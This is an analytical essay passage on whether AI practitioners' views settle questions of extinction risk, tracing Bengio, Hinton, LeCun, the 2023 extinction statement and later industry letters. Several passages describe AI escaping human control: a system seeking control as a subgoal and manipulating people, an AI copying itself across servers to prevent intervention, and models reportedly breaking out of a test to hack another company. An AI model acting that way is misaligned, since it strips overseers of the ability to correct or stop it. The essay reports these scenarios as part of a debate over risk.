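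Bengio seems to have revised his timeline first and his opinion about losing control some months later. His experience gives his opinion on timing more authority than it gives his opinion on whether people can control a superintelligence. Few people were better placed to recognise that scale had achieved what he had expected to require new ideas. But he had already read in 2019 the argument that people could lose control of AI, and any careful reader could examine it.

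Bengio also wrote that AI researchers are used to running experiments and measuring the results, but nobody has experience of machines more capable than people. Anyone judging the danger therefore has to reason more like a social scientist. His point counts against the idea that building AI is the expertise that matters here, and as an AI researcher he is well qualified to judge.

He also thought feelings had affected his judgement. He wrote that it is painful for researchers to consider that their life's work may be destructive, and that human nature inclines them to take comfort in reassuring arguments. This is one man's explanation of his own past, and he conceded that biases probably still affected him. He also complained that a BBC headline said he felt "lost" over his life's work, which he had never said. Fortune (2023) was repeating it two weeks later. He wrote in *FAQ on Catastrophic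 AI Risks*, another essay from that year, that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry".

### What Hinton already believed in 2015

Hinton changed his mind about less than Bengio did, because he had never thought a superintelligence would be easy to control. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes a conversation between him and Bostrom after Hinton's keynote speech at the Royal Society in London. Hinton said he expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070 and was in the "hopeless" camp, by which he meant that political systems would use it to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

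The reporter then asked whether people could control such a machine. Hinton replied that it was like asking whether a child could control its parents. He said a baby can control its mother because biology has wired her to respond, but otherwise there was "not a good track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. Bostrom had made the same comparison with gorillas. A journalist collecting unworried practitioners in 2015 could have included Hinton based only on his predicted date, and readers would not have learned that he accepted the most alarming part of the argument.

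He was no more worried in 2018. He told Ford that a machine might be able to converse competently for two hours in 10 to 100 years, and that there was only a very small chance of this happening before the end of the next decade. He thought nuclear war and a lethal virus made by a disgruntled graduate student were much bigger existential threats, and said people should be worried about those, "not ultra-intelligent systems".

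In early May 2023, Hinton announced that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Fortune (2023) quoted an interview in which he said he had "suddenly switched" his views and now expected AI to become much more intelligent than people. DW reported that he had previously thought such machines were "30 to 50 years or even longer away". According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*, his tentative estimate was now 5 to 20 years, the same range as Bengio's.

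Hinton had long believed that artificial neural networks were inferior to brains, and one of his reasons for changing his mind was technical. According to Bengio's summary of a talk Hinton gave in Cambridge that May, human speech carries only about 39 bits of information per second, while digital computers can pass what they have learned from one model to another many orders of magnitude faster. A system that used only the same principles as the brain would therefore automatically surpass it. Hinton already knew part of this argument in 2018, when he explained to Ford that one person cannot give another the strengths of the connections in their brain, and that these would be useless to someone whose brain was wired differently. Identical copies of a program do not have that problem, because what one copy learns fits all the others.

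His other reason was the one Bostrom had called instrumental convergence. MIT Sloan reported that Hinton's big worry was that someone would give AI systems the ability to create their own subgoals. In a fuller version of the remarks, collected by AI Impacts, he said that a system would quickly realise that more control "is a very good subgoal because it helps you achieve other goals". He said such a machine would not need anyone to give it physical power, because if it was much cleverer than people it could talk them into doing what it wanted. In February 2024 he called a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity in the next 20 years "a reasonable number".

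Someone who deferred to Hinton would have worried about viruses in 2018 and about AI in 2023, though he was an equally great authority on neural networks in both years. It was reasonable for him to change his mind, because he had since seen evidence about how well they worked, but the reversal also shows how much his earlier calm had depended on a forecast. Bengio's reversal was not wholly independent of Hinton's, since the same few systems had surprised both men and Hinton had partly persuaded Bengio.

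### "Rarely the people who actually build AI models"

The outsider argument was still in use that spring. LeCun, by then chief AI scientist at Facebook's parent company, Meta, called people who warned of severe and imminent danger "professional scaremongers". He said it was a "simple fact" that people terrified of human-level AI were "rarely the people who actually build AI models". Brooks had said almost the same in 2017, though LeCun allowed for exceptions by saying "rarely".

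LeCun's critics replied that Bengio and Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with him, had just spoken out. That was a good answer if LeCun meant that no serious researcher was worried, but two people cannot disprove a claim that something is rare. Whether he was right depends on what he meant by "terrified". Surveys found that most researchers were not frightened, though many thought there was some chance of a catastrophe, so he was probably right if he was describing their mood. Bengio and Hinton were embarrassing exceptions if he wanted readers to conclude that the people who knew AI best had found nothing to fear.

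LeCun also appears to have misjudged what the two of them thought. In a Facebook discussion that spring with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, he said he didn't think either of them believed there was any significant probability that AI would kill everyone. This was a fair reading of Bengio's stated reasons for signing the pause letter, which were mainly about misuse by people. But a few weeks later, both men signed the extinction statement.

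### Twenty-two words

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement and a list of its signatories. They agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war.

The introduction to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives two reasons for publishing it. People found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the statement was meant to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures took them seriously. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If a hundred researchers are privately worried and each believes that the other ninety-nine are not, each has a reason to keep quiet, and their silence reinforces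 the mistaken belief. A public list of names shows all of them at once that others share their concern.

*A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) quotes Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, as saying that even AI researchers commonly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", when many people would express concern in private. He called the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders. Hendrycks was promoting his own project, and nobody could check what people had told him privately. But more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by the day of publication, which supports his claim that the concern went beyond a handful of people.

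The Center got so many signatures partly by asking signatories to agree to very little. Hendrycks told Roose that it had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because this would have diluted the message. The March letter had called for a six-month pause, and few of its more than 1,000 signatories came from the leading AI companies. The shorter statement called for no particular action. The Center first showed it to a few well-known researchers, including Hinton, and it then reached several of the companies, where some staff signed.

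### Who signed

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) reads like a reply to the outsider argument. It notes that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, both signed. So did Ian Goodfellow and Bengio, who wrote a standard textbook on deep learning with a third author, and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning with Richard Sutton. The signatories also included Hinton and Bengio, then the two most cited computer scientists in the world, and Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor who was the most cited scholar in computer security and privacy. The Center checked each signature by email or through personal contact.

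Other signatories had built the best-known AI systems of the period. David Silver had helped build AlphaGo, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had worked on every version of GPT. The signatories also included DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, his colleague Shane Legg, who had worried about AI risk for more than a decade, and Dario Amodei, who now ran the AI company Anthropic.

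Between them, these people met every test the critics had proposed for being a practitioner, including the hardest, getting AI to work in products. Sutskever and two other signatories, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba, had helped found OpenAI, whose ChatGPT had millions of users.

The Center's page labels each signatory. Of the first 50 people listed, 29 (58%) are labeled "AI Scientists" and 21 "Other Notable Figures". The second group includes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, along with Bill Gates, a congressman, a climate scientist and a constitutional lawyer. The labels do not exactly match who is a practitioner. Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer, is listed as a notable figure, while Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher, is listed as an AI scientist. The Center also chose whom to list first, so the 58% figure cannot be generalized to everyone who signed.

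One of the 29 is Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, whom a headline had once cited as an authority for the claim that there was nothing to fear. But he had also told NPR that the stakes justified "time and effort" even if such scenarios were unlikely. Someone who still held exactly that view could have signed the 2023 statement, so his signature may be better evidence that the headline misrepresented him than that he changed his mind.

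The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the statement, but a few days later he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He thought the risk was similar to that of pandemics and nuclear war, worth taking seriously but not worth panicking over, and he had understood the statement to mean this. The press coverage surprised him. His reading is hard to reconcile with the statement's reference to "the risk of extinction from AI". But if he could sign without believing in that risk, some of the others may have too.

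The statement is still much better evidence of concern about extinction than the 2015 open letter, which people could sign without having a view about superintelligence. The signatures of Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Legg are also easy to interpret, because all four had explained at length elsewhere why they were worried.

No leader of Meta signed. LeCun had not signed by the day of publication, and BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* quoted a tweet in which he said AI researchers' most common reaction to such prophecies was "face palming". That October, according to The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can't agree on how dangerous it is*, he used Facebook to ask experts who did not believe in the threat of extinction to speak up, and ended up debating Bengio. LeCun evidently believed that a silent majority agreed with him, which is compatible with Hendrycks's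 earlier belief that a silent minority held the opposite view.

### What a list of names can settle

After 30 May 2023, nobody could reasonably say that only outsiders were alarmed, because the names of worried practitioners were in the headlines. The claim was already false in 2014, when Russell helped Hawking write his article, but newspaper readers at that time would have had to search for such practitioners.

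The signatures also weakened the argument's second premise as journalists had used it. Sofge and Naam had recommended that readers trust the practitioners, and had quoted a few eminent ones in support. After the statement, anyone giving this advice had to say which practitioners they meant, because a reader cannot defer to both Hinton and LeCun. To choose between them, a reader must either consult a survey of the whole field or assess the reasons each gives. No survey had found agreement that the danger was negligible.

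The list does not show that most practitioners were worried. Grace and her colleagues found roughly 20,000 researchers to invite to their survey later that year, and the first 350 signatories, some of whom were not researchers, equaled less than 2% of that number. The list also does not show that everyone else refused to sign, since the Center had circulated the statement through well-known researchers and a few companies, and most people in the field probably first heard of it on the news.

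The signatories signed because they agreed with the statement, and Scott Alexander picked the researchers on his 2015 list because they were worried. The Turing Award committee, however, chose Bengio, Hinton and LeCun for their research on neural networks, not for their opinions about extinction. None of the three was worried in 2018, but two of them were in 2023. Three people, two of whom had influenced each other, cannot represent a profession, but their views are harder to dismiss as cherry-picked.

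The signatories also did not commit themselves to a probability or a date. Someone who thought AI had a one in a thousand chance of causing extinction could sign, because even a small chance of extinction may deserve priority. Someone who put the chance at one in two, or who expected superintelligence only in the next century, could sign too. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war does not narrow down the probability or the date, since those two dangers differ greatly in likelihood and in what governments can do about them.

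The Center itself claimed too much. It headed its press release "Top AI Scientists Warn: Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", although the signatories had said only that both risks should be priorities, not that they were equally large. It then described the coalition of signatories as "establishing" that AI extinction risk was among the world's most important problems. The signatures establish only what the signatories think. Neither Hinton's signature nor Ng's remark about Mars proves whether superintelligence would be dangerous.

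People who had defended Bostrom had complained for years that critics judged his argument by his profession instead of his reasoning. If that complaint was fair, they could not now ask the public to accept the same argument because famous computer scientists had endorsed it. They could still cite the list of signatories against anyone who claimed that practitioners agreed there was nothing to fear, since that only corrects a mistake about what practitioners think and doesn't require anyone to take Hinton's word about extinction.

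Bengio drew a different conclusion from the split. "If we disagree it means we don't know", he told the Financial Times in May 2023, arguing that if researchers did not know whether AI could be dangerous, people had to act to protect themselves. This argument does not depend on which side has the more distinguished supporters. In his August essay he supported it with the example of the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard in 1939. Fermi thought there was about a 10% possibility of a nuclear chain reaction, and that the conservative thing was to play it down. Szilard thought the conservative thing was to assume that it would happen and take every precaution. Fermi was being cautious about what to believe and Szilard about what to do. Disagreement among experts is a good reason to distrust anyone who says there is certainly no danger. It is a weaker guide to how much precaution to take,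 because a few qualified dissenters can be found on most questions and precautions have drawbacks.

### From a sentence to a programme

A year after the statement, some of its signatories explained their reasons in "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", which Bengio, Hinton and 23 co-authors published in *Science* on 20 May 2024. According to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, they asked governments to take seriously the possibility that AI would outperform people in many critical domains within that decade or the next.

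They also described how people might lose control. A system pursuing an undesirable goal could win people's trust, acquire resources and influence important decisions. It could copy itself across servers around the world to stop anyone from intervening. Schmidt had said in 2016 that people would simply start turning the computers off. This scenario answers him more concretely than Bostrom had, since there would be no single computer to turn off. The authors thought there was a "very real chance" that unchecked progress would end in enormous loss of life and the marginalisation or extinction of humanity.

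Much of the paper was about policy. It estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications concerned safety, and compared the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget of $10 million with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion. It argued that companies should have to show that their systems were safe, as aircraft makers do, instead of regulators having to show that they were dangerous. It also proposed rules that would take effect automatically if AI reached certain levels of capability and relax if progress slowed. This last proposal is sensible when the timing is uncertain, because the rules would do little harm if Brooks is right that dangerous machines are centuries away.

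Oxford called this an "expert consensus paper". The consensus was among its 25 authors, who had chosen to write it together. Some were not practitioners, including the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The practitioners also differed in what worried them. Jeff Clune, who works on reinforcement learning, thought a breakthrough in self-improving AI could now come in any month. Philip Torr, who works on computer vision, expected the benefits of AI to outweigh its harms if people were careful, and named totalitarian control of society as one of the biggest immediate risks. The paper is still more useful than the 2023 statement because readers can examine its reasons and disagree with them one at a time.

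In October 2025 Bengio and Hinton went further, joining a call by more than 1,000 experts and public figures for a ban on developing superintelligence, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that people could develop it safely and controllably, and strong public support. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* noted that Bengio had also launched a non-profit that year, LawZero, to build safeguards for AI agents.

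Under the first condition of the proposed ban, companies could not build the machine until scientists agreed that it was safe. This almost reverses the outsider argument, whose supporters had told the public in 2015 not to worry because practitioners were not worried. The condition gives experts a great deal of authority over the question of safety, though, as Bengio had said, their disagreement showed that they did not know the answer. The second condition gives outsiders a say too, because they would have to live with the result.

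### The sceptics after 2023

Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he, Hinton and LeCun had all revised their estimates of when human-level AI would arrive (Bengio, 2023, *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*). LeCun accepted that there was "no question" machines would eventually outsmart people, but he said in Paris that June that this was many years away and that it was "preposterously ridiculous" to think AI posed a grave threat. By then the three men mainly disagreed about whether people would be able to keep such machines safe.

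LeCun made his case in TIME's interview *Yann LeCun* by comparing AI to jet aircraft. He said nobody in 1960 would have put a thousand people on the first transatlantic jet without testing it, and that engineers made airliners safe over decades. Anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a jet engine to fail, he said, but designing a reliable one takes expertise, and many of the people who call AI unsafe are naive.

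This was the outsider argument again, but in the same answer LeCun admitted that AI researchers such as Hinton and Bengio could not imagine how to make these systems safe either. The argument did not apply to them because they knew the field, so he had to explain what they had missed. He proposed building systems with hard-wired objectives, so that they could not produce anything that violated their guardrails. He thought designing the guardrails would be easier than people claimed because it was somewhat like writing laws.

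LeCun's comparison with aircraft is weaker than it looks. TIME's editors added a note that the trial and error behind safe flying had killed thousands of passengers. The industry could learn from each crash because nearly everyone on Earth survived it. Bostrom claimed that people might not get a second attempt with a superintelligence, and LeCun's analogy works only if they do. His plan for guardrails also depends on someone specifying them correctly, which is the step that fails in Bostrom's examples. Even so, other researchers could test and criticise his proposal, which made it a better contribution than his remark about who builds AI models.

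LeCun also argued that intelligence and the wish to dominate are unrelated. He said people want to dominate because evolution made them a social species with hierarchies, whereas orangutans are clever and have no such desire. This answers the fear that a machine would be ambitious, but not Hinton's concern that a machine would seek control because control is useful for almost any goal. Like the paperclip system, such a machine would not need to desire power.

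He was also unimpressed by the systems that had changed Bengio's mind. He told TIME that large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, had surprised him by working so well, but were "an off-ramp" from the road to human-level AI. TechSpot reported that he later said they were not as smart as a house cat and lacked reasoning, planning, persistent memory and an understanding of the physical world. According to The Decoder, he preferred "world models" that would learn how their surroundings behave, partly by watching video. Systems built on language models have since produced original mathematics and completed long software projects. That is very hard to reconcile with his claim that they cannot reason or plan, though his claim that they do not understand the physical world has held up better.

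In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, a 2023 discussion, Andrew Ng treated warnings of doom as "another type of hype". He said they were harmful because they created unrealistic expectations, and he counted his own past optimism about self-driving cars as a similar mistake. He had argued against inflated ideas of AI for years, so it was natural for him to see the warnings as another example. But calling the warnings hype assumes that the danger is smaller than people such as Hinton believe, which is the point in dispute.

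In 2016 Eric Schmidt dismissed Hawking's and Musk's warnings about AI because neither was a computer scientist. But in March 2025 he and two co-authors, including Hendrycks, who had organised the extinction statement, published a paper on how governments should deal with superintelligence as a threat to national security.

LeCun had left Meta by May 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported an interview in which he criticised a different set of warnings. Several people in the industry had predicted that AI would eliminate a large share of entry-level office jobs. He called these predictions wrong and "extremely destructive", and said people should listen to economists instead, most of whom do not build AI. That is good advice if expertise has to fit the question, since economists study employment and AI researchers do not. But it is hard to reconcile with his 2023 remark, because if building AI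 does not make someone an authority on jobs, it is not obvious why it should make them one on human extinction. His second reason for ignoring the heads of AI companies was unrelated to their expertise. He said they had "a vested interest" in making their products seem powerful.

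## The objection that insiders have a stake

In the May 2026 interview, LeCun said of forecasts of job losses, "Don't listen to CEOs," arguing that CEOs gain from "propping up the power of the products they sell" (Angelo, 2026, *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*). He also complained that some high school students were depressed because they had read that AI would cause human extinction. Critics had objected in 2015 that people who warned about AI didn't build it, but a decade later the objection to many of them was that they built it and profited from the fear.

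This change began the day the extinction statement came out in 2023. Critics could no longer call the worry an outsider's mistake, but they could still ask what the signatories stood to gain.

### Fear as advertising

Some critics thought the signatories were advertising. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* quoted Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, who called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff thought the companies were bluffing, like someone who shouts "hold me back!" before a fight. A company that says its product could end the world is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful, and investors may notice only the claim about power. Rushkoff also told the magazine that most of the people involved "mean well".

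In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Goudarzi (2023) quoted the linguist Emily Bender as saying that "AI bros" were pointing at a monster to distract people from what their companies were already doing, such as taking data and wasting energy. Goudarzi also asked why AI's makers would keep improving a technology that frightened them when, unlike a tsunami, it was under their control.

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, criticized the quality of the argument rather than the motives of the people making it. She called much of the talk "more rhetoric than grounded analysis", according to the institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023). That criticism would apply equally to a speaker with no commercial stake in AI.

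The advertising charge is more convincing for warnings about job losses than for warnings about extinction. An employer might well want to buy a machine that replaces half the office, so LeCun had identified a plausible sales pitch. The chance that a machine might kill everyone is a less plausible reason for a customer to pay more for it.

At least one investor thought the warnings were bad for business. In August 2026 Gavin Baker complained on a podcast that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was feeding public hostility to AI, which had contributed to opposition to new data centres. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Baker wanted Amodei to present AI more positively. Amodei replied that he didn't think warnings were the main cause of the hostility, and that the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered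 the benefits they had promised. Neither man had measured the effect. Frightening talk could both impress investors and put off the public, so anyone who calls it marketing needs to say which audience it is meant to persuade.

The dates also count against the idea that companies invented the fear to sell products. Legg expressed his worry before he co-founded DeepMind, and Amodei expressed his four years before he co-founded Anthropic. Both may repeat their worries more often now because doing so is useful.

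### Fear as a way to shut out rivals

The other charge is regulatory capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues define this in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* as an industry co-opting regulation to put private welfare ahead of the public's. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI, has made this charge most persistently. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a speech that AI was "a real and mysterious creature", not a predictable machine. PYMNTS reported that Sacks responded by accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" based on fear.

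Sacks repeated the charge after Amodei published a plan for legislation on 30 November 2026. Amodei wanted Congress to consider mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators stationed inside AI companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote Sacks's objection that these are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He said the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

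A fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's. Suppose that complying with such a law cost $10 million a year. Anthropic, whose revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August 2026 by Kahn's account, would spend less than 0.02% of its revenue on compliance. A start-up with revenue of $10 million would spend all of it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) also pointed out that the largest companies already have the lawyers and security teams that a certification process would require.

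Amodei answers that the rules he supports exempt small companies. The threshold in SB 53, a California law that Anthropic backed, is $500 million. In an August post reproduced by The Code, he added that Anthropic's preferred way of pacing AI would slow the very best models but not companies that were catching up, which would hurt the leaders' business. Rules that worked this way would help rivals rather than shut them out. But Lawfare notes that start-ups contest Amodei's claims about protecting them.

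Sacks made a more specific objection in October, when he criticised a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a frontier model. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he allowed that some of its ideas "could be reasonable" for true frontier companies, but thought it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. This is a good point, because computing gets cheaper and ordinary companies will in time cross any fixed threshold. Legislators could deal with it by raising the threshold as the frontier moves. The objection is about how to write the law, so someone could accept all of it and still think that superintelligence was likely to kill everyone.

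Although Sacks has accused Anthropic of a commercial motive, he said in March that the company might have acted for ideological reasons, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a partisan site that sides with him. This concession does not weaken his case against the rules, because sincere people can also write rules that entrench their employer. But it makes the accusation a poor reason to think that Amodei is lying about the danger. To support that conclusion, Sacks needs a separate argument that the danger is small, and in September he told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fear was "becoming a panic".

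Some critics who want regulation also distrust the companies asking for it. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, criticised Trump for opposing rules, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, granted that Amodei's concern might be genuine, but objected to giving so much influence to a man whose company was winning the race, preparing to go public and boasting of a $30 trillion market. In *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI, told Axios that in every sport "you have to separate the referee from the team players".

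The objection is soundest when it is used to keep insiders from deciding what the law should be. A stake in the outcome is a much weaker reason to ignore what they say they have seen. For example, a company's engineer who reports that its boiler may explode is a useful witness, even if nobody would let the company write the rules for inspecting boilers.

### Alexander's complaint

In May 2015, Scott Alexander pointed out a problem with combining the two objections. A reader of his list of worried researchers had commented that believers in superintelligence are more likely to go into AI, just as optimists about life on Mars are more likely to become astrophysicists. Alexander replied on Slate Star Codex that he didn't mind people distrusting AI researchers as biased, but that anyone who also distrusted everyone else as ignorant had "successfully ruled out ever trusting anyone".

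The bias in question was enthusiasm, since few people in 2015 were getting rich by warning about AI. But the complaint applies at least as well to financial bias. If a critic dismissed Hawking because he had never built AI, and now dismisses Amodei because he sells it, it is very hard for anyone to give a warning that the critic would accept.

Another reader, Steve Johnson, gave the best answer. He wrote that the two claims were independent, and that both groups could be "untrustworthy for different reasons". He was right. A patient can sensibly ignore a neighbour's diagnosis because the neighbour has no medical training, and still be wary of a surgeon who recommends an expensive operation that the surgeon would perform. It may even be that nobody available deserves much trust.

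However, the patient has only lost two sources of advice. They still don't know whether they are healthy, and have to look at the scan or ask someone else. Someone who distrusts both Hawking and Amodei is in the same position. If neither group's word counts for anything, its reassurances don't either, and only the argument is left to judge. That means asking whether capable systems would tend to resist correction, as Bostrom claimed, and whether LeCun's guardrails would hold. Another of Alexander's commenters made the related point that giving everyone else's opinion no weight amounts to trusting yourself completely.

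A stake usually makes testimony weaker evidence without making it worthless. Goldman's way of weighing an expert's opinion shows this, here with invented numbers. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. Suppose also that a company head would warn of it with probability 0.8 if it were real and 0.6 if it were not, because warnings help the business either way. After hearing the warning, the listener should raise the estimate to 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.54), or about 13%. The estimate would stay at 10% if the company head were equally likely to warn in both cases, and it would fall only if the company head were more likely to warn when the danger was not real.

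Goudarzi's question suggests a reason to doubt that insiders truly fear their own product, since people who did would surely stop making it. But people do work on things that frighten them, as Hinton admitted to Bostrom in 2015. Someone who expects a rival to build the product anyway may also see little point in stopping alone.

### Whose interest points which way

Company heads can both gain and lose from warning about AI risk. They gain if investors believe AI is very powerful, and perhaps if new laws burden their rivals more than themselves. They lose if a frightened public opposes data centres, or if legislators impose rules that slow them down. Their position alone doesn't show whether they are sincere, so their signatures are weak evidence.

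Sacrifices by insiders are better evidence of their concern than statements. Kahn reports that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after its models broke out of a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. These delays were short, and the public knows about them from the companies themselves, but they were a greater sacrifice than signing a statement.

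Salaried researchers usually do better when their employer does, so their interests are much the same as those of company heads, though they have less influence over the law and more to fear from displeasing their managers. Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely, which implies that he had not felt free to do so as an employee. If so, the silence of other employees is poor evidence that they are unworried about AI.

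Professors who work only for a university have less at stake. Russell had written a book about the danger, and academics who study AI safety need grants, so he had some interest in people taking the subject seriously. Bengio now needs donors for his non-profit, LawZero, but he founded it two years after he changed his mind. These interests are small compared with a share in a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Both men also had a reason to keep quiet, because their reputations rested on a technology they were now calling dangerous.

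Both objections are weakest against Hinton. He helped invent the methods, he no longer works for a company that sells them, and his warnings make his life's work look worse. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he told the audience that he and his colleagues had always assumed it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. Shivaune Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that he now thinks superintelligence is closer than he had believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. He could still be wrong, but critics have to say where his reasoning fails.

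The same test applies to the practitioners who reassured the public between 2014 and 2017. Ng worked for Baidu, LeCun ran Facebook's AI laboratory, Schmidt was chairman of Google's parent company, and Brooks's company sold robots designed to work beside people. All four companies benefited if the public was not afraid of AI, because frightened people might demand regulation or refuse to buy the products. LeCun was also worried about research funding. Alexander's post quotes LeCun's 2013 remark, "Hype killed AI four times in the last five decades", from an article that explained how disappointed expectations lead to cuts in research budgets.

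Journalists at the time hardly raised this objection. Fusion presented Ng's job as the reason to believe him. A reader who discounts Amodei's warnings in 2026 because he sells AI should have discounted Schmidt's reassurance in 2016 about as much, for the same reason. Schmidt's interest was simpler, since it is hard to see how Google would have gained from public alarm.

But Ng and LeCun probably meant what they said. Littman and Selman worked for universities and were about as calm, and LeCun has continued to play down the danger since he left Meta. Employers' interests therefore cannot fully explain why these researchers were calm in 2015, nor can company profits explain why Russell was alarmed.

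The people who accuse AI companies of self-interest have interests of their own. Sacks comes from venture capital and Gavin Baker is an investor, and people who fund start-ups tend to gain from light regulation. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) asked whether each side was hypocritical, Sacks because of his ties to Silicon Valley money and Anthropic because it was raising billions to build what it said it feared. Both may be, but that would not settle whether fixed costs would crush start-ups.

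### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI might soon do AI research itself, and that there was a real risk that progress "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control" the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow such progress deliberately, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

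akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories that day. It had 867 names and 267 anonymous entries, and the largest groups came from Anthropic (533), OpenAI (330), Google (191) and Meta (62). Among them were the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Amodei. Krakovna and Matthew Rahtz, who had both written about the risks years earlier, signed as employees of Google. Not everyone on the list was a practitioner, since it also included a recruiter and an account executive.

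Critics responded quickly, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026). Some saw large companies trying to keep out competitors. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks similarly told the companies in September to slow down and ask for nothing in return.

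The signatories had anticipated this. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, because the others would carry on. Similarly, fishermen may all want a smaller catch so that the stock survives, but one who stays in port alone loses income and saves few fish. The reasoning is sound, though it is also convenient for a company that wants to keep going. It applies better to Amodei than to the recruiter, who could not have stopped anything.

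thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a blog post about the letter, includes a count by Andrew Trask of the share of staff who had signed by that evening. He found 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind, or about 4% overall. His staff totals came from LinkedIn, so the shares are rough. The letter therefore doesn't show that most employees were worried, and some of those who didn't sign may never have seen it.

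The differences between companies are hard to interpret. Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI, and its chief executive had signed, so an employee there risked little by signing and might even have pleased the boss. Signing was probably more awkward at Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on the day of the letter that his rivals' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Meta's chief scientist and dozens of colleagues signed anyway. They evidently disagreed with Zuckerberg, so the company's interest cannot explain both opinions. The anonymous signatories gained no personal publicity.

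The letter is good evidence that concern inside the companies extends beyond executives with a product to promote. It is weaker evidence of how strong the concern is, because the signatories asked only for the ability to slow down later. In December, however, VandeHei and Allen reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

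### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. He led work at OpenAI on making AI do what people intend, and later ran safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In November 2026 he opened the Hinton Lectures by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he meant AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and a president could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military.

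A week later, in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the risk of a takeover in the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and well above 10% if companies went ahead at full speed. He thought there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down.

Christiano is an insider, but he has a stake. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he said he was speaking as a private citizen. He also runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the problem he was describing, and alarm about AI makes that work seem more important.

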